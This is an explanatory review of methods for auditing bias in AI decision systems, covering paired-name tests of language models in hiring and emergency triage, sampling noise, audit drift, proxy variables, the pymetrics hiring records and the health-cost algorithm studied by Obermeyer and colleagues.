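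An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to the attribute. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. When the researchers deleted the directions instead of moving everyone to the midpoint, some models could no longer give valid answers. Decisions that change after such damage are poor evidence that a model was using race, so an experimenter has to check that the edited model can still perform its task.

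## Paired-input tests of language models

A paired-input test compares a system's outputs on two versions of a case that differ only in a protected attribute. Customers of a commercial language model can run this test because they control the inputs, even though most cannot inspect or edit the model's internals.

The lender's postcode model uses repayment records to assess group 1 and postcodes to assess group 2. A paired-input test can reveal this imbalance, which confusion matrices do not show. Suppose the model receives each applicant's group as an input, and a tester resubmits the 100 applicants from group 2 as members of group 1, with the same records and postcodes. The approval rate stays at 50%, but the decision changes for the 32 people for whom the record and postcode models gave different results.

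The tester doesn't need true labels, because the test compares two outputs with each other rather than with the applicants' actual outcomes. Unequal base rates cannot explain a difference in outputs, because the same cases appear in both groups.

### From job applications to prompts

Economists developed the method to test employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan replaced the employers with 14 language models. They created pairs of candidates who differed only in name, matched four pairs to each of 6,006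 real job advertisements, and asked each model to answer yes or no to calling each candidate.

Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names had no effect, these pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split:

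(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, after a correction for testing many models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' efforts to align their models caused it. However, only one model was from 2023, which is little evidence about the older generation. The size of the gap also seems to depend on the prompt, since Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when their prompts included realistic details about the employer.

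Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, put different names on 554 résumés and used three embedding models to select the 10% most similar to each job description. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had the advantage in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test. Separate averages for race and gender would understate this disparity. However, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. The models may therefore have responded partly to how common a name was.

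The format of the question can create a disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) forced nine models to choose between two résumés. Minority applicants were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the disparity disappeared when they could declare a tie.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models always returned a tie. When asked the purpose of these requests,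 the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank candidates of varying quality, with the names rotated among them.

### Separating an effect from noise

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured how often this happens in a medical setting. They gave a model 16 invented cases ten times each, without changing a word, and compared its answers on six yes-or-no decisions. Two answers to the same question differed 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the randomness to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached through a provider.

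A tester who changes a patient's race and finds that 8% of decisions change therefore cannot attribute all of those changes to race. Suppose the model says yes with probability p₁ to one version of a case and p₂ to the other. Two answers to the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and answers to different versions differ with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = average disagreement within versions + (p₂ − p₁)²

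Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers 30% of the time on one version of an input and 40% of the time on the other. Two runs on the same version then give different answers 42% of the time for the first version and 48% for the second, an average of 45%. Two runs on different versions give different answers 46% of the time. The ten-point difference between versions therefore raises the flip rate, the share of pairs with different answers, by only one percentage point.

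Counting the changes in each direction is more informative. In this example, the model answers yes only to the second version in 28% of pairs and only to the first in 18%, a difference of ten percentage points. But this difference can miss effects that cancel out. In the lender's postcode model, 16 decisions change each way, so the directional difference is zero even though the flip rate counts all 32 changes. To find such effects in a model that answers partly at random, a tester has to run both versions of each case several times.

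Rewording unrelated to a protected attribute can also change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The researchers then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only five of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and none of the five involved gender.

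This method can still detect a consistent bias. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether biographies described a professor or a nurse, changing the text from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The change altered the model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, so counting changed answers alone would have made the bias look negligible.

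### Emergency triage by teams of models

Some developers now have a team of several copies of a language model discuss a case before deciding it, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests whether such teams also correct racial disparities.

The researchers tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 120 cases from the records of real emergency patients. The models had 14 to 70 billion parameters. The versions of each case differed by only one word, as in "a 47-year-old White male" and "a 47-year-old Black male". For each version, the models assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and made five other decisions, such as whether to order tests.

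Each team had five copies of one model. The copies answered independently, revised their answers in two rounds of debate, and passed them to a final step that made the decision. Teams had one of four structures: copies could read the answers of all the others, read those of two neighbours in a ring, read only those of the previous copy in a chain, or exchange answers through a central copy. The researchers ran every combination of model and structure three times.

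This table shows the results before discussion and for the final decisions. Each paired reading compares the median of the five independent answers for one version of a case with the median for the other version.

| Model | Paired readings with different triage | More urgent for Black version | More urgent for White version | Gap after discussion, across four structures (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
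| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |

All 20 combinations of model and structure gave the Black version more urgent care on average. Of the 60 runs, 57 had a gap in this direction and three had none. The structure with the largest gap varied by model, so no structure was reliably fairer than the others.

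One case shows how discussion can remove disagreement but leave the disparity. The patient had a history of cardiac arrest and a fever after a recent procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3 for the White version, while three chose level 2 and two chose level 3 for the Black version. After one round of debate, those two switched to level 2, so the final decisions were unanimous at level 3 for the White version and level 2 for the Black version.

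Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the changed decisions. The models answered with considerable randomness, and their flip rates are within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found, for other models and cases, when the input did not change. In another of the triage cases, the Qwen3 team rated the White version 4, 3 and 4 in three runs, and the Black version 3 every time. But noise does not explain the direction of the changes. Across the five models, 462 readings were more urgent for the Black version and 112 for the White version. These readings come from the same 120 cases, so they are not independent, and Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for the gaps. The study gives good evidence of a general tendency to rate the Black version as more urgent, but not of differences between individual teams.

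Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care for Black patients, though it may sound like a benefit, makes care depend on identity instead of need, uses scarce emergency resources and exposes some patients to unnecessary tests.

Someone who read only the models' explanations would have had no reason to suspect a consistent disparity. In a further set of runs, the researchers had Qwen3 and Mistral teams explain every answer. The final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Some of these differences must be noise, and an accurate explanation of those would not mention race either.

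The study also found a possible disparity between men and women that did not appear in the teams' final decisions. When Qwen3 copies communicated through a central copy, their recommendations for imaging changed after the first round of debate in ten cases, each time in favour of male patients. These ten cases are weak evidence because they were picked out for having changed, but they illustrate how a team can treat patients differently during debate and still reach final decisions that do not differ by sex.

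### Would an accuracy check have found the gap?

Wang and colleagues argue that a fairness check based on accuracy would pass these teams. They compared the teams' decisions on 60 cases with the triage levels in the hospital's records. The average error ranged from 0.71 to 1.01 levels, and it never differed by more than 0.044 between the Black and White versions.

That accuracy difference seems small beside the average error, but the triage gap is also small, at no more than 0.069 levels. Moving a decision by one level changes its error by at most one level, so a small triage gap can produce only a small accuracy difference. For MedGemma teams in which every copy could read all the others' answers, the triage gap was 0.053 and the accuracy difference was 0.044. The model tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so its more urgent ratings for the Black version were often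 closer to the hospital's. With only 60 cases, the study can't show that accuracy was really equal, or that a larger accuracy check would have missed the disparity.

The triage gap is also a difference between two group averages, because averaging the differences within pairs gives the same number as subtracting the average level for the Black versions from the average for the white versions. An ordinary comparison of outputs by group, in the spirit of demographic parity, would therefore find the gap in these data. Pairing makes the gap detectable by reducing its standard error, which is its typical error due to chance. Suppose triage levels have a standard deviation of 0.7 between patients. Comparing 120 Black patients with 120 different white patients would give a standard error of 0.09 levels, more than any of the gaps in the table above. With 120 pairs, of which about 9% differ by one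 level, the standard error would be about 0.03. Pairing also rules out the possibility that one group was more ill.

### Which repairs worked

Telling the model to ignore race at the final step, or removing race from the case description it read there, did not consistently narrow the gap. Each change moved the gap by at most about 0.02 levels. The five copies had already chosen their triage levels by then, and the final step mostly combined them. Warning every copy about stereotypes and asking it to set them aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap grew from 0.033 to 0.078 levels.

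The researchers' preferred fix gives each copy a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The final step reads the version with no race stated. This produces only one decision per patient, so there is no pair of final decisions to compare. Wang and colleagues measured the gap, at the end of the debate, between the copies that had read the Black and White versions. When every copy could read all the others, this gap was 67% to 94% smaller than the original gap in final decisions. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap was larger than the original for three of the five models.

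A simpler fix was to withhold race from every copy from the start. The two versions are then identical, so the stated race cannot affect the decision. Accuracy stayed within 0.04 levels of the original teams'. Averaging the final decisions across the racial versions also removed the gap, because every version then gets the same decision. The mixed team keeps the discussion, but the study does not show that it is fairer to patients than these simpler methods.

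### How long a result lasts

A provider can change or withdraw a model after an audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same test over 13 months to see how well the results held up. Models from five providers acted as venture-capital investors, reading a business pitch and a founder's profile before deciding whether to invest and how much. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each run tested 216 combinations 25 times each, and the whole audit took 248,400 calls.

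Of the four models tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The prompts were identical, but the pattern of nine measured effects had changed (p = 0.005). The table gives four of them, in standard deviations of the amount invested:

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
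| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The evidence is for the overall pattern, since no single change remained significant once Facchini accounted for the nine comparisons and for having only 36 names. The model version was also not recorded in the first round, so nobody can tell whether the provider replaced the model or changed how it ran.

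Replacement models could show the same preference in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

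The direction of the preferences was much more stable than their size. Preferences for elite universities and for female founders appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch. An audit can therefore remain a good guide to which way a type of model leans after its figures are out of date, which can happen within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the university effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. Facchini chose the university preference because it was large enough to track, and does not call it unfair, since education may be relevant to the decision.

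The notice that providers promise before withdrawing a model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of six. Google redirected requests for one model to its successor while keeping the old name in use. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

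### What a swap changes, and what it leaves

Changing one word in the input can change the medical facts. Abdominal pain raises the possibility of pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man, so a model may be right to order different tests for them. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, therefore leaves out pregnancy-related cases and complaints involving organs such as the prostate or ovaries. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance which differences would be clinically defensible for each attribute and task. Without such a judgment, the test shows that a model responds to an attribute but not whether that response is appropriate.

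Names are an imprecise signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class, and that their design cannot separate the two. Hispanic names pose a similar problem in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models that make decisions, because they do not isolate race. A model may also miss the intended signal, and equal results would then reveal little about how it would treat applicants whose race is obvious. Stating race directly avoids this ambiguity, but may make the test easier to recognise. Other cues can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

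Details that the tester holds fixed can still act as proxies for the attribute being tested. Chen and Xiao removed names from résumés and kept the stated languages identical, leaving only passages about activities and interests to suggest an applicant's ethnic background. The models identified the background 76% of the time on average, and always when the cues were explicit. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained easy to infer from word choice in anonymised German résumés written by language models, while ethnicity was hard to infer. A model may recognise an attribute without using it, as with medical images. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, any common effect of ethnic background on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

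A system can pass a swap test and still produce disparities through proxies. The bank that scores everyone on postcode would pass a test that changed only the applicant's race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) looked for a similar problem by adding sentences about 32 aspects of a patient's life to hospital cases, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three-quarters of the aspects, the two versions led to significantly different triage levels. Some of the sentences, such as one about a hospital stay in the past two weeks, could reasonably matter to a nurse. The experiment also used only one older model, GPT-4o-mini.

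The clearest example is a patient's mode of arrival. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency, and in hospital records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally ill Black patients. Changing "Black" to "white" in a case would not change how the patient arrived, so to find the disparity, Zhang had to vary the mode of arrival and then check in the records how often each group came by ambulance.

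## Records of deployed systems

Paired-input tests use cases a researcher has written or edited. The records of a deployed system contain its decisions about real people, so they can also show how large a disparity was and whom it affected. Vendors rarely share such records, but researchers have obtained unusually complete records for a hiring system and for a system that allocates medical care. In both studies, a standard measure looked reassuring until the researchers changed how they applied it.

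### Four million job applications

The company pymetrics sells employers a service that screens job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics' models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company provided the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

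Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role being filled from random people in its database. The classifier scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Because a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, the researchers treat applicants who are not recommended as rejected.

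The classifiers classify people by how they play, and race is not an input. The company also tries to remove group disparities from each model before an employer uses it.

These are the results for the four largest groups:

| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
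| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

With all positions pooled, every group passes the four-fifths test. The ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90 for Black applicants and 53.3 / 58.3 = 0.91 for Asian applicants. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result, also from pooled data.

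US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its selection rate differed significantly from that of the most-selected group, after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 82 of the 772 positions tested (10.62%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. Without the correction, the number rises to 136.

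Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, or 25.87% of all their applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, describes this figure as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average difference of about 29 percentage points.

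The method could account for part of such a gap, because comparing each group with whichever group did best tends to exaggerate differences, especially where there are few applicants. But the same method found adverse impact on Hispanic applicants at only six positions, although they sent about 133,000 applications, not far below the 155,000 from Black applicants. Chance and the choice of comparison group are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82.

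### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explains the difference between the two analyses with a system that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
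| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The warehouse job fails the four-fifths test because of its effect on white applicants, and the finance job fails it because of its effect on Black applicants. When the two jobs are combined, the recommendation rates for both groups are equal, but the extra warehouse recommendations do not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

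In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana says the real data follow roughly this pattern. The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than reversal, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. A gap of 29 points in 26% of applications lowers Black applicants' overall rate by about 7.5 points. With no gap elsewhere, the pooled rate would have been about 51% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.87, so the system would have passed even if no position had favoured Black applicants.

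The actual pooled gap was 5.8 points, less than 7.5. Some positions may have favoured Black applicants slightly, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people. The 29-point figure also uses the most-selected group at each position, which was not always the white group.

Grouping the positions by broad occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on them. Averages fell below the threshold only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

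Bommasani and colleagues found the disparity with the same impact-ratio formula, threshold and recommendations that had produced a pass, and they needed no information about how the models used their inputs. The problem was the level at which pymetrics had calculated the ratio, not the ratio itself. Separate checks by race and by sex can similarly miss a disparity against Black women.

Dividing the data more finely can reveal more bias or less. In the Berkeley admissions data, dividing applicants by department removed most of the apparent bias against women. The right level of division depends on where the decision is made. At pymetrics, each position generally had its own model and applicants, and a person who applied for one job was not competing for the others.

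### Gaps in the hiring records

Dividing the data also leaves fewer people in each comparison. Bommasani and colleagues excluded any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

About 62% of all applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, often because the employer had not allowed pymetrics to ask. The researchers therefore expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. That is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, because complete data would probably increase both. It is less clear for the 10.62% figure, because the untested positions may have had more or less adverse impact than the tested ones.

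The applicants were also spread around the world. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country. US employment law would not cover many of these positions. Where people from several countries applied for the same job, a racial gap may partly reflect differences between countries.

The records also lack any measure of how well people would have done the job, so they can't be used to calculate any criterion that needs a true label. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation under US law, but it does not prove that an employer acted illegally. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that met the same business need.

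The causes of the gaps are also uncertain. Each model applied the same formula to everyone, and race was not an input, so the groups must have differed in how they played the games. The study does not establish which differences mattered or whether they were relevant to the job.

Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she repeats a friend's observation that risk aversion looks different in someone living at the poverty line. She also notes that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be diverse. Either explanation could be right, but she says the paper contains no causal evidence.

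A third possibility is that the company's attempts to remove disparities did not carry over to real applicants. An earlier study, funded by pymetrics, inspected seven models and confirmed that they had been trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. A model that meets such a constraint on one set of people can violate it on another, as the chest X-ray networks did when moved between hospitals.

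Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's (2026) *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. A more recent audit of the product, prepared to comply with New York City's law on hiring tools, had different results. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reports that in 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and no group with a reported ratio fell below 0.91.

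The models may have improved since 2022, but the audit cannot settle whether individual positions still have adverse impact. It gives one selection rate per group across all the models, and this kind of figure concealed the earlier disparities. It also leaves out 317,513 people of unknown race, about twice as many as it includes.

### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also used the records to study repeated rejection of the same applicants, a harm that no comparison of group rates can detect, even for a single position. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice. If both employers use the same model, 40% will be. Each employer's selection rate and impact ratios are the same in either case.

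Different employers shared 42 of the pymetrics models. Most positions had different models, but pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so several models could score the same performance.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, only about 3% of these people would have been rejected all four times. The researchers' baseline, which uses the rejection rates of the positions people applied to, was also significantly below the observed figures. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but that is only about 20 people.

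To find out whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people for whom they obtained results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying more widely, but only to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

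For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined the earlier experiment, which sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlation may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The experimenters designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because employers had little reason to agree about who was better. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers working independently could reject the same weak candidate. A stronger test would follow real applicants to employers that use different screening methods. The pymetrics data show that rejections were correlated, but without a measure of applicants' quality they cannot show how much of the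 correlation came from employers sharing a vendor.

### A score that was right about costs

The second set of records concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex needs. Places were expensive, so the health systems wanted to give them to the patients who needed them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year.

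Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

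The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. It was meant to identify patients with great medical needs, but its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

The scores looked fair when checked for calibration against costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

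Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the comparison using health instead of costs. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Measurements in medical records also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

Both sets of results can be correct because the hospital's Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. As possible explanations, Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on barriers to care such as transport and work, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat them. A lack of coverage cannot be the reason, because all of these patients had insurance.

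A simplified example shows how unequal spending can make an accurate prediction biased. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. A white patient qualifies with three conditions, but a Black patient needs four. Perfect predictions would be perfectly calibrated for costs in both groups. More accurate cost predictions would not help a Black patient with three conditions, because that patient's true cost is $4,500.

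The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem either. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Of the patients whom the score automatically identified for the programme, 17.7% were Black. To estimate what the figure would be without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

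This figure describes a simulated swap of patients, and no trained model achieved it. The swap uses the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which a hospital choosing patients in advance would have to predict. A more practical comparison comes from three new models that the researchers trained on the same hospital's data, each with a different target. For the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk, the results were:

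| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the models to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, but more of the illness, than those selected by predicted costs. None of the models used race as an input.

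Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the doctors had chosen the same numbers of people at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses that it misses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the comparison understates the bias. The researchers also had to assume that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

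After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with costs, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. At the time of publication, the two groups were working on a better target for a future version of the product.

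The case has since become a standard test for research on biased labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* uses it to test AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased target and help a developer choose a fairer one. The test compared the same three targets using the records of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. The paper reports that the method could identify the least biased target even from this small sample. That would be useful to a hospital with little data, provided it had recorded an alternative to costs.

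*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same programme to study how the choice of inputs affects a score whose target is biased. Extra inputs can do harm in such a score. Suppose a developer adds the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic. People who live far away may receive less care because they find it harder to see a doctor, and so cost less. The new input therefore improves the cost predictions, but it also lowers these people's scores relative to those of equally ill patients in the city.

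### Tracing a disparity to its inputs

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the disparity because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with patients' later costs and health. An auditor who examined only how the algorithm used its inputs might not have found it. A paired-input test that changed a patient's race would have shown no effect, because race was not an input. Feature attributions would probably have pointed to diagnoses and past costs, which seem reasonable predictors of medical need. The fault was in the algorithm's target, and comparing health rather than costs at equal scores revealed it.

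Records are less suitable for measuring the effect of a single input. Patients with high past costs also tend to have more diagnoses and take more medication, so comparing them with other patients mixes several effects. To isolate the effect of one input, someone has to change it and run the model again. The pymetrics study shows that this can be feasible with a deployed system, since the company rescored hundreds of real applicants on request. The company could rerun the same models, altering one game measurement at a time, to find which measurements produce the gap at a particular position.

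Neither study looked for cases like the lender's postcode model, where equal outputs hide an imbalance in how the model uses its inputs. The studies therefore don't show how often deployed systems have such an imbalance.

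## Interviews, standards and law: how bias is managed

Developers are best placed to find out whether a system uses its inputs unevenly, because they have both the model and its data. In interviews, however, few report measuring even differences in outputs between groups.

### What developers check

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. When asked how they checked their systems, only three named explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance scores such as accuracy, and 12 made limited checks or none. These figures count people, not teams, and the categories are not clearly separate, since one person in the last category said "No metrics... only accuracy".

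The most thorough of the 26, a data science manager, used Fairlearn to compare demographic parity, equalized odds, impact ratios and calibration. A computer-vision engineer used LIME and Shapley values to learn which features influenced a model's decisions, and said the explanations had helped accuracy. The engineer did not mention comparing the explanations between groups, a step that could reveal an input-use imbalance.

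When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 interviewees left it out of the decision. Four treated it as a core value, and six were willing to negotiate. Ten said their organisations did not formally document fairness requirements.

The sample probably understates how often developers of hiring or lending systems use fairness metrics, because some interviewees worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where a model may make no decisions about people. One interviewee's example of a fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic equally well on all types of road.

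De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, studied the warning signs of bias that developers recognise. They questioned 25 professionals on four projects at one software company in mid-2024, observed internal discussions and read test documents. Participants described projects where high overall accuracy had hidden poor results for under-represented groups. One said that a model trained on unbalanced data might reach 90% accuracy and yet have "completely misclassified an entire class".

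These accounts show that developers know about the problem but are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The quotations mostly describe what might happen, and a "class" can be either a sign-language gesture or a group of people. The input images were another warning sign. Developers simplified their task by photographing people against plain backgrounds that contrasted with their skin and clothing, and a model trained on such images may fail in a crowded shopping centre.

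### What the people affected would check

People without AI training often choose different tests from those experts use. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to assess a credit-rating model with 20 input features. Participants chose which features to check for unfairness, picked a metric for each and set the largest disparity they would accept.

The analysis covers 26 participants. On average they chose about six features, including some that no discrimination law protects, such as whether the applicant had a telephone. Nobody chose demographic parity. The most popular metric was counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a person's result would stay the same if one feature changed and the others did not. This is a paired-input test, so many participants were in effect asking how the model responded to an input, even though the study classed the metric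 as a measure of outcomes. For age, those who chose this metric would on average accept a disparity of 6%, far less than the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows.

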